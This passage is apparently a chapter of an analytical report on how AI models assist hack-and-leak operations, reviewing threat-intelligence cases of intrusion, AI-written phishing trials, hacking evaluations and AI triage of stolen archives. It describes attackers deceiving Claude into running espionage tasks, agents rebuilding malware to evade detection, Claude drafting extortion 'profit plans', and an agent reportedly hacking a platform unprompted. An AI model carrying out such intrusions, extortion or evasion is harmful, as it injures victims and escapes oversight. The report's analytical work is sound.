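Handala published one of its statements in English, Hebrew, Arabic and Spanish, with a Farsi version on an associated channel. This doesn't establish that it used a language model, because a person or an older translation program could also have translated the statement. In 2017, the first French tweets about Macron's invented bank account already looked machine-translated.

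A language model could now do some of the work in past campaigns faster. It could have helped the GRU officers who looked up English phrases for Guccifer 2.0, but those searches took at most 37 minutes, and reporters covered the documents despite the awkward English. Reading Podesta's 50,000 emails was a much larger job, but in 2016 the GRU could leave much of it to WikiLeaks, journalists and curious members of the public, who did it for free.

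## Intrusion: getting into accounts and networks

In 2016 the GRU got into John Podesta's mailbox two days after sending him a phishing email, but took weeks to collect the Democratic National Committee's emails from its network. AI could plausibly help more with network intrusions, because they require far more skilled work.

### What the work consists of

Operators first choose a target and learn who works there, which email addresses they use, and which software runs on the servers. They then get in by deceiving someone into handing over access, usually through phishing, or by exploiting a software flaw. Inside an organisation's network, they look for more passwords and for the machines that hold the data they want, then copy the data. An operator who wants one personal mailbox can skip most of this, because anyone who can log in can usually download everything in it.

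Models have helped real attackers with all of these steps, and research is the most common use. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) noted that attackers mostly use models as ordinary users do, to look things up and solve technical problems. Some asked for the staff hierarchies of large companies. One tried to learn which model of computer a particular person used, and asked for photographs of that person using it.

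APT42, a hacking group backed by Iran, used Google's Gemini to find its targets' email addresses. The Record reports that the group also gave Gemini a target's biography, asked for a pretext that would get the person to engage, and used Gemini to translate phishing messages. In 2024, Google linked the group to phishing against people around both US presidential campaigns, but there is no public evidence that it used Gemini in those attacks.

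SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes a China-linked group, APT24, that used Gemini to gather intelligence and develop attack tools. The group also researched how to anonymise leaked data before passing it to journalists and influencers. This suggests the intruders were considering publication, though SecurityWeek mentions no later leak.

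### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and says investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

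The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They built a framework that divided each attack into technical tasks, assigned them to several copies of the model and tracked the results over several days. They used mostly standard open-source tools for security testing, so the new part was the coordination.

People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords inside the network, and which data to take. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and sorting its contents, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. In both, people spent very roughly one minute for every 20 to 30 minutes Claude worked.

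Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work over the whole campaign. It bases the estimate on the pace and volume of activity, which peaked at several operations per second, much faster than a person could type.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. So the operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

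### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security specialists disliked the report. The most practical complaint collected by The Stack was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Without these traces, outsiders could verify very little. The researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI.

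Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models at the time, so it had its own interest in opposing such regulation.

Other critics doubted that the model could have done so much. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa called the operation "a hybrid model" under human direction and argued that existing scripts could have been similarly efficient.

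In the same article, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial but thought the critics had missed the main point, that an AI had done most of the coordinating. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University suspected exaggeration but found some details convincing, including the invented findings and the low success rate, which a company writing an advertisement would probably have left out.

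Later evidence answers some of the criticism. Anthropic's September 2026 report did include indicators of compromise for several actors, and Microsoft independently described one of the methods in it. Google has since found attackers running AI agents unrelated to Anthropic. None of this confirms the 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002, which is based on logs that only Anthropic has.

The percentage is also a poor measure of uplift. A port scanner, a simple program that checks which services a computer offers to the internet, has always done nearly all of the work of scanning. Uplift depends on whether the group could have attacked 30 organisations at once with its existing staff and scripts. A well-resourced state group could perhaps have done so without the model by adding people.

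### GTG-20006

Anthropic's 2026 case is closer to what a hack-and-leak operation needs, because the hackers stole a large amount of correspondence. Anthropic calls the hackers GTG-20006 and connects them to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz".

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, exploration and live attacks, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group also scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so Anthropic's count probably omits some organisations that the group only scanned.

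The confirmed thefts were serious:

- The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body.
- It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components.
- It took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.
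- In North Africa it broke into a government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

AI played a part in every phase. It helped build target lists and the phishing system, ran commands on victims' machines under the hackers' direction, and extracted and organised the data. The hackers mostly stepped in to refine the automated workflows.

The group also had agents check whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuild the malware if they had. Such agents would have given the GRU officers who lost their malware on the Democratic network in 2016 a better chance of getting back in, though nobody knows whether they would have succeeded. Anthropic says only that "at least in theory" attackers can now adapt faster than defenders can respond.

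However, GTG-20006 is weak evidence that AI lets new people carry out such intrusions, because Russian state hackers were stealing government mail long before they had Claude. The case shows a different kind of uplift, in which an experienced service works faster and more widely.

### Students and criminals

Two of the operators in a third case, GTG-10007, were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

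The two undergraduates were more or less junior professionals, which makes this less surprising than it sounds. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Someone still has to confirm "possible" flaws, and the group confirmed several in its own laboratory.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50014, had a different kind of experience, since the collective was already known for large data thefts. In one compromise, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they used one software provider to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work.

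One French-speaking affiliate carelessly left passwords in the code of the group's own tools and exposed the address of a server used to stage attacks. Yet their automated search for exposed passwords provided the entry point for most of the breaches that Anthropic linked to them. In the past, an investigator might have taken this carelessness as a sign of an amateur who would not get far.

### What Google has seen

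Google has evidence from beyond Gemini's users because it also owns Mandiant, a company that organisations hire after a breach. Its regular reports are therefore the best public record of how attackers' use of AI has changed, at least in detected cases.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that AI had mainly made attackers more productive in research, deception and malware development. In May, it reported the first case of criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals were planning to attack many systems at once, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have stopped them.

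The evidence for AI involvement was in the code, which contained long, textbook-style explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an attack, but did not believe the model was Gemini.

The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing servers. Exploiting it still required a valid username and password, so even in this case, which seems to show AI at its most inventive, the criminals would have had to steal or buy a login first.

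Google Threat Intelligence Group's September edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers AI agents. According to CyberInsider, a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud account used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to search for vulnerable systems and collect passwords from them. The agents fixed errors as they worked. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours and yielded thousands of credentials belonging to other parties.

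CyberInsider also describes a China-linked group that tried unsuccessfully to build an agent for exploring targets. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that AI had helped the operations of all threat actors (*We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). That may be right, but it is an expert's assumption and doesn't quantify the benefit.

In September, Google had not seen anyone run an automated system that found and used zero-days against real targets from start to finish. Two months later it reported a similar system that exploited newly patched flaws instead. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google named exploit_agent and which was found on a server its operators had left exposed. When a software maker published a fix, exploit_agent identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and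 ran it, with no person involved. The server held data stolen from victims, and the targets seem to have included French websites in media, entertainment and education.

The flaw is no longer a zero-day because a fix has been published. This gives some protection to organisations that install updates immediately, but many take longer. Whether "first" in Otto's headline is accurate also depends on the definition, since JadePuffer, the ransomware operation from July, could also be called the first. In both cases, somebody had to build the system and decide to run it.

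Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, up from about 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. But a single month is a small sample, and the count does not show how many of the 22 involved AI. Defenders have also started using AI to look for flaws, which could change how many are found.

AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most of them failed.

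*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's overall judgement that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". Attackers still use stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but they do so faster and against more targets. Google adds that current agent systems give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

Once the data has been stolen, being detected through those traces matters less to a hack-and-leak operator, who plans to reveal the theft anyway, than to a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for years. Detection still hurts the operation, because the traces may help investigators identify the culprit, and in 2024 the suspected Iranian hack became a bigger story than the documents.

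| Operation | Targets | Reported result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful of confirmed intrusions | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| GTG-20006, 2026 | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least eight organisations | Directed intrusions and refined the workflows |
| GTG-10007, 2026 | About 50 organisations | Data from a company and a government agency; access to a retailer | Built the workflows and took part in some intrusions |
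| Credential theft, 2026 | Unknown | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Broke into the first cloud account and wrote instructions |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | French websites, among others | Stolen data from an unknown number of victims | Built the system and set it running |

### Phishing trials

Threat reports rarely show how the same attack would have gone without AI. Phishing is easier to test, since researchers can send different emails to different people and count the clicks.

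The best-known trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), divided 101 participants into four groups. In the group that received ordinary, untargeted phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. Personalised emails written by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked. The system found accurate and useful information on 88% of the participants.

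With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on 54% is roughly 20 percentage points. The trial therefore gives good evidence that personalised emails beat generic ones, but it can't establish that the AI was exactly as good as the experts. It also measured clicks, and a person who clicks may still refuse to type in a password.

Newer results are mixed. Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, has compared phishing emails from its AI agent with those from its human specialists. In 2023 the AI was 31% less effective than the humans. By March 2025 it was 24% more effective: 2.78% of recipients fell for its emails, compared with 2.25% for the humans' emails. Hoxhunt has a commercial reason to publicise a dramatic trend.

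In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The trial doesn't show whether emails written by a human would have done better.

The click rates range from under 3% to over 50%, depending on who received the emails and how personal they were, so a rate from one of these studies can't be assumed to hold for a political campaign. The comparison between AI and human writers is more informative. The GRU targeted over 300 people in 2016. At Hoxhunt's rates, 300 emails would fool about eight people if AI wrote them and about seven if a human did, and either number is enough for an operator who needs one good mailbox.

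The quality of the writing was therefore probably never the main limit. Language models save labour. A team would need weeks to research 300 people and write to each of them personally, while software can do it for very little money. That should matter most to operators who have few staff or don't speak their targets' language.

### Cyber evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on hacking tasks of varying difficulty. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. These single tasks leave out much of what makes a real intrusion hard, so the institute also built simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long series of steps.

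One of these simulations has 32 steps, from the first exploration to complete control of the network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

No defenders were watching the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute pointed out that a real company with good monitoring would be harder to attack. But AI agents have broken into real networks too. Otto mentions that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently without anyone having aimed it at a specific victim.

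Every confirmed misuse in Anthropic's cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic restricts what outsiders can do with Mythos. The threat reports therefore show what attackers did with weaker models, while the evaluations show what they might do with models that most of them could not freely use at the time.

These tests also measure a model working alone, so none of the figures above come from comparing people with and without AI. A trial that made this comparison would need to include both complete beginners and people with some training, because a model might help one group much more than the other. Until someone runs a large trial of this kind, claims about how much AI helps beginners rest on case studies.

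### Has AI closed the skill gap?

Anthropic's September 2026 report claims that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It cites a hacktivist, a scattered set of criminals and a state espionage operator, who each ran multi-victim campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* concludes that investigators can no longer assume a sophisticated attack comes from a government.

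Only some of those examples support the claim. The state operator already had state backing, and the criminals belonged to a collective with a record of large thefts, although the careless affiliate is a reasonable example of someone achieving more than their skill would suggest. The best evidence is the hacktivist, GTG-50029, who apparently worked alone and still used a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites. But this is only one person, and Anthropic selects its most notable cases, so the claim may be true of a few determined individuals and much less true of the average one.

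The opposite view is that a lack of skill never kept attackers out of the mailboxes that hack-and-leak operators want. The cybersecurity professional Daniel Card made a version of this argument while mocking the reaction to GTG-1002. According to The Stack, he complained that most organisations cannot even get their staff to use decent passwords, and that attackers still ruin them with simple scripts.

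The record supports Card on this, since attackers got into most of the personal mailboxes in past campaigns, probably including Kash Patel's, through phishing or stolen passwords. Google Cloud attributed 83% of the compromises in its threat report for the second half of 2025 to compromised identities, such as stolen logins. Even the AI-assisted criminals of GTG-50014 mostly started with stolen credentials.

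Both views can be right because they are largely about different targets. In 2016, a patient amateur could get into a personal mailbox protected by a reused password, and that is still true. AI adds little to any single attempt, but it lets one person try many more mailboxes, which suits groups such as Handala that will publish whatever embarrassing material they can get. Automated password theft on the scale that Google described could also increase the supply of old logins that such groups rely on. That is only a possibility so far, since at least some of the stolen credentials were for cloud and AI services rather than personal email.

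AI makes a bigger difference for an operator who wants an organisation's internal files. That kind of break-in used to require people who could find their way around an unfamiliar network and keep their access when defenders noticed. Political parties, prosecutors' offices, small ministries, think tanks and newspapers hold plenty of material worth leaking, and many have no full-time security staff. They used to be partly protected because few people had both the ability and the interest to attack them. GTG-20006 and the French targets of exploit_agent suggest that this protection is weakening.

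Attackers can also reach their targets through other companies. GTG-50014 reached about 200 customers through one data-storage provider, and GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run hotel wifi to reach particular guests. A campaign can therefore lose its data through an overlooked supplier even if it trains all its staff to recognise phishing.

Breaking into a website does not necessarily give an attacker the correspondence of the people who run it. An automated attack on a newspaper's web server, for example, may yield a list of subscribers but no letters. In its account of exploit_agent, Google does not say what the operators took from the French sites, or whether any of it would interest a reader.

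The evidence is thinnest for well-protected individuals, such as a candidate whose staff use strong authentication on every account. GTG-20006 targeted roughly that kind of person, including former senior officials, but Anthropic does not say how careful they had been. In 2025, GTG-1002 had considerable resources and a capable model but got into only a handful of its 30 targets.

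## Triage: finding the usable documents in a stolen archive

An intruder who copies a whole mailbox also gets newsletters, calendar invitations and years of small talk, so somebody has to find the few documents worth publishing. In 2016 the GRU could leave most of that work to WikiLeaks and reporters. An operator who wants to choose what comes out, or to publish before a particular date, has to do that work before releasing anything.

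### Why the work takes so long

Law firms have the best figures on reading speed, because they record their hours. The parties to a lawsuit usually have to hand over relevant documents, and in large commercial disputes they must search hundreds of thousands of documents, often millions, to find them, according to the Law Gazette. In 2026 the American law firm Redgrave published a test in which 24 reviewers searched the records of an opioid manufacturer. *Results Are In*, by the firm's co-managing partner, Keeling, reports that the team needed about 1,123 hours over seven business days. That is 30 to 40 documents per person per hour, depending on whether the hours cover the whole collection of 45,004 documents or only the 34,409 that the team read first.

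At that speed, one person working 40 hours a week would need 31 to 41 weeks to read the 50,000 emails that the GRU took from John Podesta, and 9 to 12 weeks to read the 15,000-message mailbox that the hacktivist GTG-50029 stole. Both estimates may be too high because many emails are shorter than company records, but reading either set would still take one person a long time.

The largest leaks are far too large for one person to work through. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and more than 100 other media partners spent a year on the 11.5 million files in the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak from an offshore law firm. These are the consortium's figures, as repeated in Leapable's *Investigations workspace*, a page advertising document software.

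Most documents in an archive are useless to the person searching it. Redgrave's expert judged 7.3% of a sample relevant to the lawsuit, and in a collection of 569,034 emails used to test legal search tools, the median share of relevant emails was 0.6%. Scandals are rarer. The BBC listed 18 revelations from the Democratic emails. Even if all 18 came from Podesta's mailbox and each rested on a single email, only about one in 2,800 of the emails there would have contained a revelation.

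The people searching a stolen archive have to separate the documents that might be useful from the rest. They also have to translate material when the victim speaks another language, as is normally the case for a foreign intelligence service. They summarise long exchanges so that someone senior can decide whether to read them. They also need the political judgement to know what a particular public would care about and whether it has already heard the story.

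In 2016, GRU officers could search a computer for "hillary" without political judgement, but they had to ask an American what to make of a document on voter turnout. The people behind the Macron leak seem to have had the same problem with documents on French politics.

### Operators who have used models on private material

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that attackers would use AI to analyse stolen data faster and identify the most valuable material. It expected roughly the same benefit at this stage of an attack for well-resourced states, organised criminals and lone hacktivists. By May 2025, the agency judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that attackers were "almost certainly already" using AI to process stolen data. The 2025 assessment excludes influence operations, and neither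 document describes a case.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how a criminal it calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code in a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data rather than locking their computers as ransomware gangs usually do.

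Claude extracted thousands of individual records, such as bank details and patient information, and organised them by how they could make money. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, generally between $75,000 and $500,000. The ransom notes quoted exact financial figures and employee numbers, and the threats matched the regulations in each victim's industry. For each victim, Claude wrote a "profit plan", which compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the files.

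This is closer to editorial selection than plain filing is, because the model was choosing what would hurt the victim most. It is hard to tell how well it chose, because the sample plans and notes Anthropic published are simulations and the company does not say how many victims paid.

One of two cases involving conversations in Anthropic's September 2026 report is GTG-14010, an operation aligned with the Chinese government that was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. The operator used tools unconnected with Claude to copy messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then turned the messages into structured records in Chinese for the operator, who, Anthropic says, knew no Arabic. The records included profiles of people who might be easy to approach because they were short of money, separated from their families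 or disillusioned. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese police could put under pressure.

GTG-84006 was a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group. It impersonated a real activist and talked to the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was helping to write the replies. The network then analysed about 51,944 archived messages, almost exactly as many as were in Podesta's mailbox, to build psychological dossiers on dozens of people in Iran.

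None of these was a hack-and-leak operation. GTG-2002 wanted money, GTG-14010 wanted informants, and GTG-84006 wanted to persuade and recruit. In the two conversation cases, the operators gathered messages by monitoring groups or by deception, and Anthropic does not describe them publishing any. The spies in GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 also had Claude sort what they stole, and there is no sign that they published it.

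The cases do show that operators will give a model tens of thousands of private messages, sometimes in a language they can't read, and act on what it finds. A hack-and-leak operator could presumably do the same. But all three operators knew in advance what kind of information they wanted, such as a debt, a relative in Xinjiang or a cash balance. The cases are therefore good evidence for leaks that expose personal details, like Handala's, where the operator wants addresses and identity documents, but weaker evidence for political leaks, where the best document may be one the operator didn't think to ask for.

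Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* reports that the hackers used ChatGPT to make sense of what they had stolen, and that it produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers. The case is less relevant here because, according to the security company SOCRadar, the data consisted of things like server configurations and login details. Reports on those would help someone break into more machines, but leaking them wouldn't embarrass a politician.

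Anthropic also describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This is the closest public evidence to a before-and-after comparison of analysts' labour, but Anthropic gives no staff numbers for either period and no measure of the investigations' quality.

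### How well models sort documents

Lawyers have tested the lawful version of this task, and they usually report two measures. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of the documents it flags that turn out to be relevant:

- recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents
- precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents flagged

A search can score perfectly on recall by flagging everything, which would be useless, so each measure needs the other.

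In Redgrave's test, a generative AI tool called aiR and the team of 24 reviewers searched the same opioid records. Older machine-learning software helped the reviewers by choosing which documents they read next. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances; mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. Someone looking for a scandal would use a similar test, since scandals are also about conduct.

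An expert separately read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. The published percentages correspond to these counts within the sample:

| | aiR | 24 reviewers with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 224 | 120 |
| Relevant documents found | 64 | 47 |
| Relevant documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

The AI tool found more of the relevant documents but also flagged 160 irrelevant ones, while the team flagged 73. It took about 18 hours of one lawyer's time, 98% less than the team spent.

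That saving shrinks if somebody has to read what the tool flagged. Across the whole collection, the tool would flag about 10,000 documents, which would take 250 to 330 hours to read at the team's speed. Including the lawyer's 18 hours, the saving would still be roughly 70 to 75%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argued that the two results are not comparable. The team counted a document selected by the older software only if a junior lawyer agreed that it was relevant, while the AI tool's choices went through no such check. When Cormack and Grossman applied this check to both, the AI tool's recall fell to 59.5%, slightly below the older software's 64%. When they removed it from both, recall was 97.2% for the older software and 88% for the AI tool, although the older method would then have required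 far more reviewing time.

Cormack and Grossman also tested their own 2016 method, which learns from a sample of human decisions. After 2,000 decisions it was about as effective as the AI tool, and it took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware once the documents were in a suitable format. Both sides have a stake in the argument. Cormack and Grossman have spent years developing such methods, and Keeling's summary appears on the website of the company that sells aiR.

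A well-staffed intelligence service could have sorted stolen email by machine ten years ago, so a language model adds less to the service's abilities than a comparison with hand sorting suggests. But the older method needs someone who can read the language to make those 2,000 decisions, while a language model needs only a description of what to look for. The uplift should therefore be largest for an operator working alone or in a foreign language.

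Human reviewers are not a very consistent standard either. One common measure of agreement divides the number of documents that two reviewers both marked relevant by the number that at least one of them did. In the studies Cormack and Grossman collected, pairs of professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. One archivist who judged the same documents twice scored only 0.60 to 0.81 against his own earlier decisions.

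Lawyers and leakers also need different things from a search. A law firm that misses a third of the relevant documents may have to justify this to a judge, but a leaker loses very little by missing that many if the rest include something newsworthy. The aiR result, with high recall and many false alarms, was tuned for lawyers. The Redgrave test did not measure how often the ten top-ranked documents are newsworthy, which would be the important number for a leaker.

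The study did not test translation, summary or political judgement either. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that every result in the study is a yes-or-no label. The same software also writes summaries and case narratives, which lawyers already rely on, but there is no answer key for marking a narrative.

### How newsrooms use models on large releases

Once they have the documents, hack-and-leak operators face almost the same problem as journalists. Both need a story, but they don't need every relevant page.

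The New York Times used AI on the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein released by the US Justice Department, which included roughly 3 million pages, 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images and videos. *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper's entry in the Online Journalism Awards, describes an AI agent that answered reporters' questions about the collection and gave them leads, with citations, "in mere minutes". For another story, reporters had AI score more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for traits such as rambling, then chose a small set of examples themselves.

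The entry gives no error rates, and a newspaper competing for a prize will describe its successes. According to the entry, the Epstein agent compared its findings with what the Times already knew and had reported. A document is news only if it is new, and a newspaper that has covered a subject for years can supply the knowledge needed to judge that, while a foreign operator has to get it elsewhere. A model's training data will include a lot of coverage of a well-known politician, but much less about a regional party official or last week's news.

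The Times trains reporters to treat model output as leads rather than facts and to check every quotation or finding against the documents. Other newsrooms seem to work similarly. GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists, describes reporters using models to find passports and identity documents in leaks and then discarding the false positives themselves. It concludes that AI works best on narrow, well-defined problems. CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, a research review, likewise finds that AI mainly lets journalists handle more material, and that humans still make the core judgements.

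Finding passports is a narrow task but one of the most harmful uses of a leak, so the advice to keep tasks narrow is little reassurance to the people whose documents are in the archive.

### What models get wrong

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources, the sort of questions a reporter might ask about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They gave the tools up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the subject. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM.

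The sample is small, one person marked all the answers, and the models date from the summer of 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The types of error are more informative than the error rate. The models rarely invented names or numbers, though they did fabricate several quotations. More often, they overinterpreted. In one answer, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention. The models also lost track of who had said what, and stated a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact.

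Misattribution would be an especially serious problem in summaries of political email, because people quote their opponents, make jokes, and forward rumours to dismiss them. If a campaign worker forwards a hostile allegation with the comment "can you believe this?", a summary that drops the attribution could present the allegation as the campaign's own view. Anyone who opened the email would see the error, but people use summaries to avoid opening every email.

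A reader who lacks context can also miss a usable document. A message such as "do what we agreed on Tuesday" means nothing to someone who doesn't know what was agreed. An experienced political reporter might guess what it refers to, and so might a model that had the messages before and after, but nobody has measured how often a model would.

Checking catches some of these errors, though the checker can also be wrong. Redgrave's expert re-reviewed 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI had marked relevant. After seeing the AI's reasoning, he changed his mind on ten. Keeling treats these as documents the AI helped a human find. Cameron replies that the study can't show whether the expert was corrected or merely persuaded, because no second expert reviewed the changes. The problem is worse when the operator can't read the language. The GTG-14010 operator couldn't judge the Arabic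 in the recruitment messages, and had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert to check them.

Judging authenticity is harder still. A target who expects a break-in can plant false documents, and an archive that has passed through several hands may contain forgeries added along the way. Hagar and colleagues found that the models seemed to treat all claims alike, without assessing how well each was supported. That finding doesn't come from a test of forgeries, but it gives little reason to expect a model to flag one unprompted. A model might notice a wrong date or an odd job title, but a careful forgery contains no such slips. Exposing it usually requires evidence from outside the text, such as technical records of when the file was made or a conversation with its supposed author.

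This weakness hardly matters to someone preparing a tainted leak, but it is a serious risk for a group that wants a newspaper to publish its material, since one planted document can discredit the whole release.

### Is this where AI saves the most?

Judging by labour alone, language models could probably help with triage. In the Redgrave test, they cut about 1,100 hours of reading to 18, or to around 300 with a person checking the results. No controlled evidence on intrusion shows as large a saving in human hours. The test left out translation, which should add to the saving when the archive is in a foreign language.

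Saving labour changes the outcome only if a shortage of labour was what stopped the operator. The Macron leakers had at most eleven days between the newest stolen email and publication. At the Redgrave team's speed, six to eight French readers working eight hours a day could have gone through all 21,075 emails in that time, and an intelligence service can find that many people. The GRU held Podesta's mailbox for 200 days, and the file on JD Vance was a single document that needed no sorting.

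An operator can also skip triage by publishing everything and letting the public search it. This worked in 2016 but less well in 2017, when reporters had too little time to go through the documents. Now that newsrooms have AI tools, a mass release just before an election might produce stories sooner than it did in 2017, and the operator would then benefit from the newsrooms' use of AI.

The people with the most to gain are those who could never have assembled the eight readers. A lone hacktivist with a dozen victims, or a small group holding an archive in a language none of them speaks, would previously have had to publish documents they hadn't reviewed or give up. So would an operator who wanted to release one damaging document a week for months, because that requires knowing the archive well from the start.

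No public case shows that a language model picked a politically damaging document out of a stolen archive and that the document was then published. The closest is GTG-50029, which involved a search platform for stolen records, but the platform was built for looking up people by name.

Such cases may have gone unnoticed, because triage leaves few traces. Outsiders can examine a phishing email that reaches its victim or a fake image that reaches the public, but a leaked email looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. Requests to summarise documents also resemble ordinary office work, and an operator can avoid AI companies by running an open-weight model privately. Anthropic found a similar setup in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform uses models on the service's own machines to write dossiers on people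 from their phone records. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban had no effect on the finished platform.

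## Framing: turning documents into a story, and forging or altering them

Most stolen documents mean little to an outsider, so the operator has to tell readers what they are looking at, why it matters and who is releasing it. Sometimes the operator can build the story from authentic documents alone, by choosing a few, leaving out the context and writing a headline that exaggerates what they say. If the documents contain nothing damaging, the operator can also alter some or add forged ones, which makes the release a tainted leak.

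Language models look well suited to this stage because they can write a headline, translate it and draft an imitation of an official letter, though whoever made the best-documented tainted leak, in 2016, wrote very little.

### The Satter documents

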